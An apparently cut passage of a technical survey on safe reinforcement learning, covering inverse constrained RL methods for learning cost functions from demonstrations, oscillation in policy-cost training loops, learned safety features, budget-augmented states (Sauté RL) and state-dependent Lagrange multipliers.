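Labelling takes a person's time for every new batch of episodes. Recordings of people doing a task safely are often easier to get, and they also contain information about danger. A driver who regularly takes 40 minutes for a trip that could take 25 is influenced by something besides travel time. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes the reward is known, compares the expert's behaviour with the behaviour that would earn the most reward, and searches for a cost function that explains the difference.

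The reward has to be known because many combinations of reward and cost would explain the same demonstrations. Even with a known reward, demonstrations cannot distinguish between cost functions that differ only in states the expert never visits.

### Alternating between policy and cost

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual procedure with a small grid. With no cost at first, the policy takes the most direct path to the goal. The algorithm then forbids the part of that path that the expert did not use. The policy finds the next best path, the algorithm forbids that one too, and these steps repeat until the policy reproduces the expert's route.

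Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to neural networks and continuous movements. A network $\zeta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 estimates whether an action is allowed, and $1-\zeta$ is its learned cost. The method assumes that the expert produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;e^{\beta r(\tau)}\prod_t\zeta(s_t,a_t)$$

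so high-reward trajectories are likely unless they contain a forbidden step. Here $\beta$ sets how closely the expert optimises the reward. Making the demonstrations as probable as possible gives the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\zeta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\zeta$ is the best entropy-regularised policy under the current cost. Following this gradient lowers the cost where the expert goes and raises it where the policy goes. The two effects cancel where both go equally often.

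The formula for $P(\tau)$ holds only in deterministic environments. The gradient is correct only if the samples come from $\pi_\zeta$ itself, so the constrained reinforcement learning in each round has to finish before the cost changes. Anwar and colleagues used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier for this step and gave no proof that alternating between policy and cost updates converges.

### How the alternation can cycle

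The cost and the policy are now trained in an adversarial loop, as in a two-player game. The policy is trained to find reward that the current cost permits, and the cost is retrained to penalise whatever the policy does that the expert doesn't.

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a left shortcut with a reward of 10, a right shortcut with a reward of 9 or a long road with a reward of 6, and the expert always takes the long road. The policy starts with the left shortcut, so the algorithm raises the cost there, and the policy moves to the right shortcut. If the algorithm now fits the cost to the newest episodes alone, nothing keeps the left shortcut's cost high, and it may drift back to zero as the network's weights change. If it does, the policy returns to the left shortcut, and the cycle can repeat forever without the agent trying the long road. As in the earlier retraining example, a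 better multiplier update wouldn't help.

Anwar and colleagues limit how far the cost can move between policy updates. They introduced importance weights mainly to save time, since training a new policy after every cost update is slow. The algorithm reuses episodes from the previous policy and multiplies each step's contribution to the gradient by

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{\zeta_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{\zeta_{\text{old}}(s,a)}$$

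If $\zeta$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the step counts a third as much, because a policy trained on the new cost would take it less often. The correction becomes unreliable as the two policies diverge, so the algorithm estimates the KL divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) in both directions and stops updating the cost when either estimate exceeds a threshold.

One of the two published bounds looks wrong. It limits the divergence from the old policy to the new one to $2\log\bar\omega$, where $\omega(\tau)$ is the product of a trajectory's weights and $\bar\omega$ is the average of that product over trajectories. If an update halves the product of $\zeta$ on every trajectory, the policy distribution doesn't change and the divergence is zero, but the formula gives −1.39. Cost updates usually push $\bar\omega$ below 1, which makes this bound negative, so early stopping would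 depend on the bound in the other direction, which is sound. The exact divergence, $\log\bar\omega-\mathbb{E}[\log\omega(\tau)]$, can be computed from the same weights.

Anwar and colleagues found that importance weighting and early stopping both mattered in a five-seed ablation on the simulated cheetah. In the main experiments, the cheetah and a four-legged ant could get more reward by running backwards into a forbidden region. The complete method matched the expert's reward, as did a variant of GAIL, an imitation method that trains a classifier to tell the learner from the expert.

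The difference appeared when they froze the cost learned with the ant and used it to train two other robots. Only the cost from their method let the new robots reach expert-level reward. With the GAIL variant's cost, the robots never broke the constraint but earned less than robots trained with no constraint, presumably because the cost ruled out far too much. A smooth training run that ends up matching the expert is therefore weak evidence that the learned cost is right.

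### Keeping a mixture of past policies

In the example with two shortcuts, the cycle stops if the algorithm fits the cost to episodes from all earlier policies. Both shortcuts then keep a high cost, and the policy takes the long road in the third round. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on this idea. The method also allows the expert an average cost up to $\beta$ (here a cost limit), whereas Anwar and colleagues assumed that the expert never breaks the constraint.

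In the theoretical version, the inner solver finds the best policy within the limit and adds it to a set $\Pi$. The cost update then solves

$$\max_c\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le\beta$$

which makes even the cheapest past policy as expensive as possible while keeping the expert $\pi_E$ within the limit. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the last policy added is equivalent to the expert's. Both steps must find exact global solutions, the number of possible policies must be finite, and no other policy may earn exactly the expert's reward. In the worst case, the algorithm has to go through every policy first.

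The proof guarantees less about the cost than about the policy. It uses the cost $\hat c=\beta r/J_r(\pi_E)$, which is a rescaled copy of the reward. Until the algorithm finds the expert's policy, every policy in $\Pi$ earns more than the expert, so $\hat c$ puts all of them over the limit. The argument therefore holds even if the learned cost only forbids earning more than the expert and doesn't identify real dangers. Such a cost would be useless for a different task.

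The practical version maximises the average cost of a weighted mixture of past policies, which is much easier to compute but no longer has the guarantee. In experiments on two grid worlds and two pole-balancing tasks, removing the mixture and its weighting caused cycling and divergence on one of the grid worlds. On the pole-balancing task with the simpler constraint, every version converged quickly. Giving more weight to policies unlike the expert's improved results slightly more.

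Gaurav and colleagues found another oscillation inside the cost update, which must keep the expert's cost below $\beta$. When they enforced this limit with a Lagrange multiplier on a grid world, the multiplier oscillated. The share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint was high at first and then fell. They instead used a fixed penalty on the expert's excess cost, which avoided the problem.

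### No-regret updates and several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write the game out in full:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_\pi\;J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)+\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big)$$

Their cost update also uses all past policies. It chooses the cost that maximises the average separation between these policies and the expert, minus a regulariser that prevents abrupt changes. This rule has low regret.

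The safety proof is short. Let $c^*$ be the true cost, $T$ the episode length and $\bar\epsilon$ the average regret per round, scaled by $T$. Low regret over $N$ rounds means that

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\big(J_{c^*}(\pi_i)-J_{c^*}(\pi_E)\big)-\big(J_{c_i}(\pi_i)-J_{c_i}(\pi_E)\big)\Big]\le\bar\epsilon\,T$$

The inner solver gives each policy $\pi_i$ a limit equal to the expert's own cost under $c_i$. If the solver meets that limit, the second bracket is never positive and the proof can drop it. The policies' true cost then exceeds the expert's by at most $\bar\epsilon\,T$ on average, so at least one policy is within that margin. With 1,000-step episodes and an average regret of 0.01, the average excess is at most 10. Each policy also achieves at least as much reward as the expert, because the solver found the highest-reward policy within the limit and the expert's policy meets that limit.

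If the inner solver exceeds its limit by $\eta$ on average, the same argument gives a bound of $\bar\epsilon\,T+\eta$. The guarantee covers only the best round, which may not be the last, so Kim and colleagues use validation data to choose among the learned costs.

To make the inner solver work in practice, they used PID control of the multiplier and started each round from a policy that imitated the demonstrations. They also set the limit above the expert's cost at first and tightened it later, because the expert's cost under a crude early cost function can be so low that the learner can't make progress within it. In tests with these aids and three seeds, ten rounds recovered a limit on the ant's position almost exactly, and the policy earned more reward than the expert at a lower true cost. On a speed limit, the error in the learned constraint fell from 0.249 to 0.006, but the policy's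 true cost was still 21.6 above the expert's. These tests were fairly easy because the learned cost was a linear function of the one relevant quantity.

Demonstrations of a single task may not show which unvisited states are dangerous. An entropy-regularised policy gives every reachable state some probability, so the cost update tends to penalise every state the expert didn't visit. Kim and colleagues address this with demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. They trained on ten goals in a maze where the simulated ant could walk through walls but incurred a cost for doing so. A cost learned from one goal included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging ten separately learned costs didn't help, but learning one cost from all ten goals recovered most of the maze.

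The theory requires many more tasks than this. Identifying the true cost completely requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions. A weaker guarantee, for average performance on new tasks, requires a number of tasks that grows with the square of the episode length. The maze experiment also used a planner with ready-made movement skills as its inner solver, so it is evidence that learning from several tasks works, but not that training with a multiplier is stable.

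### Starting from a cautious estimate

Early in the alternation, the cost is close to zero almost everywhere, so the policy often breaks the true constraint until the cost is better learned. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shortens this phase by making the cost stricter when there is little evidence. Its network outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that behaviour is safe, and the algorithm uses a low quantile set by the user's chosen confidence level. For example, a confidence level of 70 percent selects the 30th percentile.

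For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2 has a mean of 0.80 and a 30th percentile of 0.75. With ten times as much evidence in the same proportion, the 30th percentile rises to about 0.78, so more demonstrations loosen the constraint. Raising the confidence to 90 percent with the original evidence lowers the estimate to 0.63.

At 70 percent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 percent on four of five simulated robot tasks. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method did badly. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues say starting cautiously meant fewer corrections later, while the other methods had to unlearn aggressive behaviour. On the walker, higher confidence reduced both violations and reward.

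The stated confidence is the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. The violation rate doesn't test this directly, because even a strict enough constraint prevents violations only if the inner solver satisfies it. The training objective also fits the quantile itself to the demonstrations, so a flexible enough network could shift its whole distribution and produce much the same constraint at any confidence level. The calibration therefore needs checking in each application.

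### When the cost is right and the policy is not

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first common benchmark for these methods, with five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks. The expert demonstrations for the robot tasks came from PPO-Lagrangian agents that knew the true constraint. Policies trained with the method from Anwar and colleagues broke that constraint in 40 percent of test runs with the cheetah, 73 percent with the pendulum and 88 percent with a swimming robot, but never with the ant. With a version that learns a distribution over constraints, the rates were 0 percent for the cheetah, 39 percent for the pendulum, 59 percent for the swimming robot and 2 percent for the ant. No method was best on every task.

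Liu and colleagues warn that a learned constraint may not produce the expert's policy even if it matches the true constraint. They attribute this to the Lagrangian inner loop, which is sensitive to the initial multiplier and the learning rate and, they say, causes large variation in training. They considered replacing the loop with CPO but expected training to take too long.

They state this as a limitation and did not test it separately, for instance by fixing the correct constraint and varying the multiplier's settings. Other results also suggest it. On the cheetah, Gaurav and colleagues recovered the constraint much more accurately than the original method did (a mean squared error of 0.05 against 0.35), but their policy matched the expert's state visits less closely. They suggest a better inner solver would help. The spread across seeds was large, however, and the speed-limit result from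 Kim and colleagues could have the same cause.

The opposite also happens in the benchmark's grid worlds, where most methods matched the expert's policy well with a constraint set larger than the true one. An engineer therefore can't tell from a mismatch in behaviour whether the cost or the inner solver is at fault.

An inner loop that has not converged can also distort the learned cost. If $\lambda$ is low when the algorithm collects episodes, the policy takes risks that the current cost already penalises enough, and the update raises that cost further. If $\lambda$ is too high, the policy is too cautious, and the episodes contain little of the unsafe but rewarding behaviour from which the cost should be learned. In either case, the multiplier's oscillation changes the cost function, and therefore the problem that the inner loop must solve in the next round.

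### Replacing the inner loop with a safety filter

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, avoid the multiplier altogether. They assume that engineers know the system's dynamics, $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$ for state $x$ and control $u$, and already have a controller that does the task without regard to safety. A barrier function $B(x)$ is zero or more in safe states. At each moment, a filter picks the control closest to the controller's choice that satisfies

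$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(B(x))\ge0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. For a robot that sets its own speed directly, let $B$ be its distance from a wall and $\alpha(B)=B$. At half a metre, the robot may approach at no more than half a metre per second, and at the wall it has to stop. A valid barrier function keeps the system safe forever, but nothing guarantees that a neural network has learned a valid one.

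Training alternates between two steps, similar to the method from Kim and colleagues. A cost network learns to separate the filtered robot's states from the expert's, and its output then labels new states for training the barrier function. The cost can still change between rounds, but finding a safe action now requires solving a small quadratic program with no penalty weight to tune.

Yang and Sibai compared barrier functions trained on these learned labels with ones trained on the true labels. The figures are percentages of runs.

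| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D robot | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 80.6 ± 4.4 | 86.2 ± 1.9 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 99.4 ± 0.8 |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 97.6 ± 1.5 | 99.6 ± 0.8 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 ± 6.6 | 1.5 ± 1.1 | 77.2 ± 4.3 | 98.0 ± 1.3 |

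The learned labels were nearly as good as true labels on the three simpler systems but much worse on the quadrotor. Part of that gap arose because Yang and Sibai, to save time, chose safe actions from a coarse grid during the alternation and trained the barrier function only at the end. Training it in every round took about 25 percent longer on the quadrotor and reduced collisions to 9.3 percent, still six times the rate with true labels.

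The method is itself sensitive to the threshold above which a learned cost counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used values between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the task, and found that a poor choice could seriously degrade performance.

One proof shows that ideal constraint learning finds every state from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failure states themselves, since a competent expert avoids them all. This set of states depends on the dynamics. For example, a heavier car needs more room to brake, so a cost learned from a light car's demonstrations could be too lenient for it.

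### Learning from fixed examples of bad behaviour

OSIL (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) removes the game by learning entirely from recordings, and it doesn't need a known reward. It uses two sets of trajectories that do the task well: a large "union" set with varying degrees of safety, and a small "non-preferred" set that is clearly unsafe, such as drives through red lights.

A network gives each state-action pair a cost $\tilde c$ between 0 and 1. If $C(\tau)$ is the discounted total for a trajectory, training maximises the probability

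$$\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

that a non-preferred trajectory $\tau_N$ is more costly than a union trajectory $\tau_U$. Some of these comparisons are wrong, because the union set contains unsafe trajectories too. Burnwal and colleagues found that this did not hurt performance, probably because union trajectories are safer on average. A second loss gives neighbouring steps of a trajectory similar internal representations.

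Because the reward is missing, the policy then imitates the union set, while a penalty with an adaptive weight keeps its predicted cost below a limit $b$. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy close to the one that generated the union set can't receive much less reward. Their proof requires a bound on the largest difference between the two policies, but the practical algorithm controls only the average difference.

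A cost model learned from demonstrations doesn't change in response to the policy, because none of its training data come from the policy. This rules out the cycle between the two shortcuts. The cost critic must still be updated as the policy changes and extrapolate to new actions, but imitation should limit this extrapolation by keeping the policy near the recorded demonstrations, where the cost model is also most reliable.

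The training data do not uniquely determine the cost function, as with the simple baseline that Low and colleagues tested. If the trajectories are equally long, adding the same amount to every step's cost changes none of the comparisons between them. The limit $b$ therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of real accidents, and a policy can consistently stay within it while its true cost is too high.

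OSIL kept a high return and was nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best competing offline method after a million training steps, averaged over speed-limit and navigation tasks with five seeds. The average can hide a task on which the learned cost fails.

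## State-based safety features compared with policy-dependent ones

The models learned from labels and demonstrations supply the cost itself. A learned model can also play a smaller role by giving the policy an extra input that signals danger, while the cost and its limit stay fixed. This input may describe the state, such as the distance to the nearest hazard, or what the current policy is likely to do there, as a cost critic's prediction does. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds directly in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* and found that a feature learned from many past policies worked best. They attribute this partly to steadier training. The benefit is fairly well supported, but steadier training is not well established as a cause.

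### Early penalties and lasting caution

Mani and colleagues' motivating example is Island Navigation, a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Stepping into water ends the episode with a penalty, and only the goal gives a reward. The agent sees a picture of the whole grid. Mani and colleagues used four maps and picked one at random for each episode so the agent couldn't memorise a route. They trained DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action, with and without one extra input, the number of moves to the nearest water.

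Both agents explored at first. Without the extra number, the early penalties lowered the estimated value of every action in every cell, dangerous or not, and the agent ended up stepping back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit ended the episode. With the extra number, the agent learned low values for cells beside the water and high values for cells three moves from it, and it found the goal. The failed run would score well on most measures of stability, since the agent seldom drowned and its returns hardly varied.

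Something similar happened with CPO when a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. A drop has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so a cost limit of 0.1 allows a drop in one episode out of ten. When Mani and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.01, the hand stopped moving. They also tried periodically resetting the DQN agent, a known remedy for relying too heavily on early experience, and got many more failures with little improvement in performance.

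The distance from any position to water is fixed by the map, whatever policy the agent follows. Most tasks don't provide such a measure, so Mani and colleagues learn a substitute from the agent's own episodes.

### The steps-to-cost model

After each episode, the algorithm goes back through the states and labels each one with $\delta$, the number of steps until the agent next reached an unsafe state. If that number exceeds a horizon $H$, or the agent met no unsafe state, the label is $H$. A network $S$ then learns to predict the label from the state, as a probability for each possible number of steps. Its loss for one labelled state is

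$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}[\delta(s)=t]\,\log S_t(s)=-\log S_{\delta(s)}(s)$$

so it pays only for giving a low probability to what actually happened. Suppose the data contain ten visits to a state. Three led to a violation two steps later, one led to a violation five steps later, and six led to none within the horizon. The best prediction is then 0.3 for two steps, 0.1 for five and 0.6 for $H$.

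The policy receives the whole distribution along with its ordinary observation, so it becomes $\pi(a\mid s,S(s))$. Mani and colleagues group the steps into bins to keep the input short. On the Safety Gym tasks, a horizon of 80 steps and bins of four steps give 20 extra inputs. Smaller bins worked better in a driving simulator, and lengthening the horizon stopped helping at around 50 steps. They acknowledge that a state looks safe if it leads inevitably to disaster but the disaster lies beyond the horizon.

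Because $S(s)$ is computed from the state, it gives the policy no new information, and a large enough network could learn to compute it without help. The feature doesn't change the best policy for the CMDP and can only make that policy easier to find.

### Results across seeds and tasks

Mani and colleagues trained the policy and the steps-to-cost model together from random weights, with five seeds per task. The table compares plain CPO with the version that has the extra inputs. For the pen and driving tasks, it shows total failures or cost over all of training. For the two Safety Gym tasks, it shows the average cost per 1,000 training steps, against a limit of 10.

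| Task | Performance, CPO | Performance, with feature | Failures or cost, CPO | Failures or cost, with feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand and pen (return; failures) | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 |
| Driving (success rate; cost) | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.34 | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| Point robot, goal (return; cost) | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 16.1 ± 1.2 | 14.9 ± 0.3 |
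| Point robot, button (return; cost) | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 | 16.4 ± 0.6 | 15.3 ± 0.5 |

On the pen task, the return rose by 73 percent and failures fell by 28 percent. If the spreads are standard deviations, those differences are about three and four standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Mani and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other on-policy safe algorithms. In all 16 pairings of algorithm and task, including those with CPO, the feature raised mean performance and lowered mean failures or cost.

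The spreads across seeds are more relevant to stability. The spread in failures or cost narrowed in 13 of the 16 pairings, though it more than doubled for CPO on the pen task. The spread in performance narrowed in seven and widened in nine. So the feature seems to make safety more consistent from seed to seed, but not performance. Neither spread measures oscillation within a run.

A separate group found less consistent benefits on harder data. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained five safe RL algorithms in a simulator that replays recorded traffic from the Waymo and NuPlan datasets. Across the ten pairings of algorithm and dataset, the feature lowered cost in seven, raised the success rate in six, and did both in only four. With PID control of the multiplier on NuPlan, success rose from 52 to 71 percent,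 but cost roughly doubled, from 2.49 to 5.17. CPO, which had gained much from the feature in the original experiments, had a lower success rate with it on both datasets (on Waymo, 82 percent with the feature and 88 percent without).

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of these differences are statistically significant. Their test pairs results on 1,000 traffic scenarios, so it can show that two sets of trained agents drive differently, but not that the difference would survive retraining. Although they trained four seeds, their published spreads also measure variation across scenarios. They also found that added sensor noise changed the actions of augmented CPO much less than those of plain CPO. They call this a stabilising effect, but it concerns the stability of a trained policy rather than the stability of training.

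### The three-way ablation

Mani and colleagues tested three versions of the extra input on top of CPO:

- **A single risk estimate:** the expected chance of reaching an unsafe state under the current policy, similar to the safety critic from Bharadhwaj and colleagues. It gave no improvement. They suggest that CPO's own cost critic already captures this information.
- **An on-policy distribution:** the steps-to-cost distribution, learned only from the current policy's episodes. It gave some improvement.
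- **A distribution from many past policies:** the same model, learned from a buffer of older and newer episodes. It gave the most.

Two proposed reasons for the buffer's advantage are that old episodes cover more of the state space and that a state-centred feature makes training more stable, whereas a policy-dependent one fluctuates with every policy update.

The ablation doesn't separate these reasons, because switching from fresh episodes to the buffer both widens the coverage and makes the feature change more slowly. It compares performance and safety, not how far each feature moved during training, so the claim about dynamics is an interpretation of better results. The on-policy distribution is mild evidence against that claim, because it fluctuates with the policy just as the single risk estimate does, yet it helped and the estimate didn't. A more informative feature can therefore outweigh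 any harm the fluctuation does.

### How far the feature depends on the policy

The label $\delta$ records what some policy did next, so the learned feature, unlike distance to water, depends on the policy as well as the state. In the earlier example of a robot one step from a hazard, a reckless policy enters the hazard half the time and a careful one 1 percent of the time. If the buffer holds equal numbers of visits from each, the model predicts a violation on the next step with probability 0.255. As the reckless episodes leave the buffer, the prediction for the same state falls to 0.01.

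The buffer has a fixed size and discards the oldest episodes first. Mani and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a model trained on everything the agent had done would eventually reflect policies too unlike the current one. They want a feature that has wide coverage but still follows the policy. This is a sensible compromise, but it means the feature is not policy-independent.

The buffer slows changes in the feature, which partly supports their explanation. If new episodes replace a tenth of the labelled visits to a state, no probability in an ideally fitted model can change by more than 0.1. If the model were trained only on fresh episodes, the prediction in the example could drop from 0.5 to 0.01 in one update.

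A feature that changes during training can disturb that training. Suppose a policy takes a risky shortcut with probability $1/(1+e^{-(2-5q)})$, where $q$ is the predicted chance of a violation soon. If retraining the feature lowers $q$ from 0.5 to 0.3, the policy takes the shortcut 62 percent of the time instead of 38 percent, even though its weights haven't changed. With 40 such choices per episode and a cost of 1 for each shortcut, the cost per episode rises from about 15 to 25. The limits that PPO and CPO place on each policy update don't prevent this change, because it comes from retraining the feature.

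A drifting feature is still a milder problem than a changing cost function, because it changes the agent's behaviour but not how safety is measured. If the agent becomes less safe, the measured cost rises and the multiplier can respond. Results on features therefore don't carry over directly to learned costs.

The best evidence that the feature's rate of change matters is in an appendix. With on-policy algorithms, which keep the policy fixed while collecting episodes, Mani and colleagues could update the steps-to-cost model more often than the policy. Doing the same with off-policy algorithms badly destabilised training. They restored stability by updating the model far less often than the policy, so that the policy learned against a temporarily frozen feature. This supports the idea that a rapidly changing input is harmful. But their feature was already trained on a buffer of data from many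 past policies, so that kind of training did not by itself ensure stability.

A fully frozen feature wasn't best either. Mani and colleagues trained the model on the button task, then froze it and used it to train a new policy on the goal task. CPO learned faster with the frozen model than without it, but a model trained from scratch on the goal task gave better final performance. Updating the transferred model during training matched that final performance and met the cost limit sooner. This suggests that steadiness isn't all that matters, although the comparison isn't clean because the two tasks have different hazards.

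### An experiment to separate coverage from steadiness

Four versions of the feature would be enough to vary coverage and speed independently, all with the same number of labelled states and the simulator's true cost:

| Training data | Fast-moving feature | Slow-moving feature |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | Retrain on the newest episodes and use the result at once | Retrain the same way, but give the policy a copy that moves 5 percent of the way at each update |
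| Many past policies | Redraw the mix of past policies at every update, so that the feature moves as much as the fast on-policy one | Keep a large buffer and change it gradually |

The slow column should perform better than the fast one in both rows if steadiness explains the gains, and the lower row should perform better than the upper one in both columns if coverage explains them. A fifth version could use the exact shortest distance to a hazard, computed by the simulator, to measure how well a feature performs when it doesn't depend on the policy.

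The researchers would also need to measure the supposed mechanism, which they could do by scoring a fixed set of reference states with the old and new features after each update and recording how far the predictions moved and how much the policy's actions changed as a result. The outcome should be the oscillation of true cost within each run, over ten or more seeds, because a better final return could come from either cause. Running the same models again as per-step costs, with the simulator's cost hidden from the agent, would show whether the answer also holds for costs.

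### The remaining budget as a state variable

One useful safety input requires no learning when the cost is known. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, whose comparison with PID control came up earlier, add the unspent part of the cost limit to the state. The budget starts at $z_0=d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

The agent receives its normal reward while $z\ge0$ and a large fixed penalty once $z$ is negative. This removes the multiplier and lets any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm train the policy. As the penalty goes to infinity, every episode must stay within the limit, which is much stricter than a limit on the average.

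Dividing by $\gamma$ makes the budget match a discounted cost, but it also makes the input grow. At $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 25 grows to 68 after 100 steps if no cost is incurred. Sootla and colleagues used $\gamma=1$ for the budget in their experiments.

Unlike a steps-to-cost prediction, the budget depends on the past. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), explains why this matters with two paths that cross inside a hazard. Suppose the cost limit is 25. One path incurs a cost of 20 before the crossing and 5 after it, and the other incurs 5 before and 20 after. Each path is safe, but an agent that starts on the first and finishes on the second incurs 40. At the crossing, the agent can't tell from its position alone which path it took to get there.

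With a limit on the average, however, the agent does not need to know this. If it picks its path at random and flips a coin at the crossing, its episodes cost 25, 40, 10 or 25, and the mean is 25. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) cites a theorem of Altman's that agrees with this result: an ordinary CMDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested the budget variable separately from the kind of limit, using an off-policy algorithm with a multiplier. The table shows their results for a car driving to goals with a budget of 25, from 1,000 episodes for each of five seeds.

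| Version | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget variable, limit on mean cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Budget variable, limit on mean cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Budget variable, limit on excess cost | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Same, with the starting budget varied in training | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

On most tasks, adding the variable changed little unless the constraint also penalised each episode's excess over its budget. On one circle task, however, the variable alone cut mean cost from 54.9 to 26.5.

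The excess-cost limit has its own stability problem because an excess is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. A bad stretch early in training therefore leaves the agent permanently too cautious. Moghimi and Ávila Pires avoid this by allowing a tiny excess. With a budget of zero, a tolerance of 0.0001 raised the car's return from 13.3 ± 4.4 to 28.4 ± 1.5.

In their follow-up, Sootla and colleagues report a larger effect on training. On a pendulum task with a limit on average cost, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging without the budget variable and almost never exceeded the limit with it. PID control also trained more steadily with the variable on a navigation task with one large hazard. Both results come from three runs, and Sootla and colleagues concede that tuning would have helped plain PPO-Lagrangian. The results don't strictly contradict those of Moghimi and Ávila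 Pires, who evaluated finished policies, because the variable may make training steadier without much changing the final policy. Smooth learning curves don't guarantee a repeatable result, though. On a box-pushing task in the follow-up, the curves looked stable, but some seeds reached a return of 15 and others only 5.

The budget is least useful when a single event uses it all up. In the pen task, the budget stays at its starting value until the hand drops the pen, when the episode has already failed. Mani and colleagues counted 9,100 failures during training for Sauté RL on this task, compared with 6,667 for CPO. On the driving task, Sauté RL's total cost was 10,170, compared with 2,715 for CPO. The comparison is a little unfair, since Sootla and colleagues say that their method doesn't address violations during training. Adding the steps-to-cost feature to Sauté RL reduced its failures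 to 6,316 and its total cost to 8,682. This makes sense, because the budget describes how much more cost the agent can incur, while the added feature describes how soon it is likely to incur some. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) combines the two ideas for learning from recorded data, using a set of safe states that depends on the remaining budget.

Sauté RL's fixed penalty is another weakness. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that the penalty is the same for a slight overrun and a disastrous one, so the agent learns little from its violations about how to make them smaller. Making the penalty very large doesn't help. On a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with extreme costs, but some of these episodes reappeared at values of 10,000 and above.

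The remaining budget is also exact only if the cost is exact. With a co-trained cost, the agent subtracts the model's estimates from the budget, so retraining the model changes the remaining budget for an identical history. An episode that had used 20 of its 25 units might have used only 10 under the new model, and the policy would then take risks it had previously avoided. The drifting cost changes both the limit and the input meant to track it.

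## Penalty weights that differ from state to state

A policy can meet its cost limit and still be dangerous in particular states, because the limit applies to an average. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, tested for this problem on Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 10 percent unsafe steps. A car trained with PPO-Lagrangian averaged 9.8 percent unsafe steps but exceeded 10 percent in 47 of 100 test episodes.

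Ordinary scatter around the limit could also produce that figure. The predicted future costs of individual states on a button task are better evidence. With TRPO and a multiplier, these predictions clustered around the limit, and about half of the states were above it.

### A multiplier for every state

Ma and colleagues replace the single limit with one for each state,

$$V_c^\pi(s)\le d\quad\text{for every starting state } s \text{ where some policy can achieve it.}$$

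One multiplier can't enforce this. Suppose the two-action example has two equally likely starting states, a quiet road where the risky action earns 1 and a junction where it earns 3. The risky action costs 1 in both. Under a limit of 0.3 on the average, the best policy takes the risk 60 percent of the time at the junction and never on the road. Holding the probability to 0.3 in each state requires a multiplier of 1 on the road and 3 at the junction. With any single value in between, the agent always takes the risk at the junction and never on the road. (The stricter constraint also lowers the expected reward, from 0.9 to 0.6.)

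A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so Ma and colleagues train a neural network $\lambda_w(s)$, with weights $w$, to output the multiplier for any state. Their algorithm, FAC, moves these weights by gradient ascent:

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[(V_c^\pi(s)-d)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\big]$$

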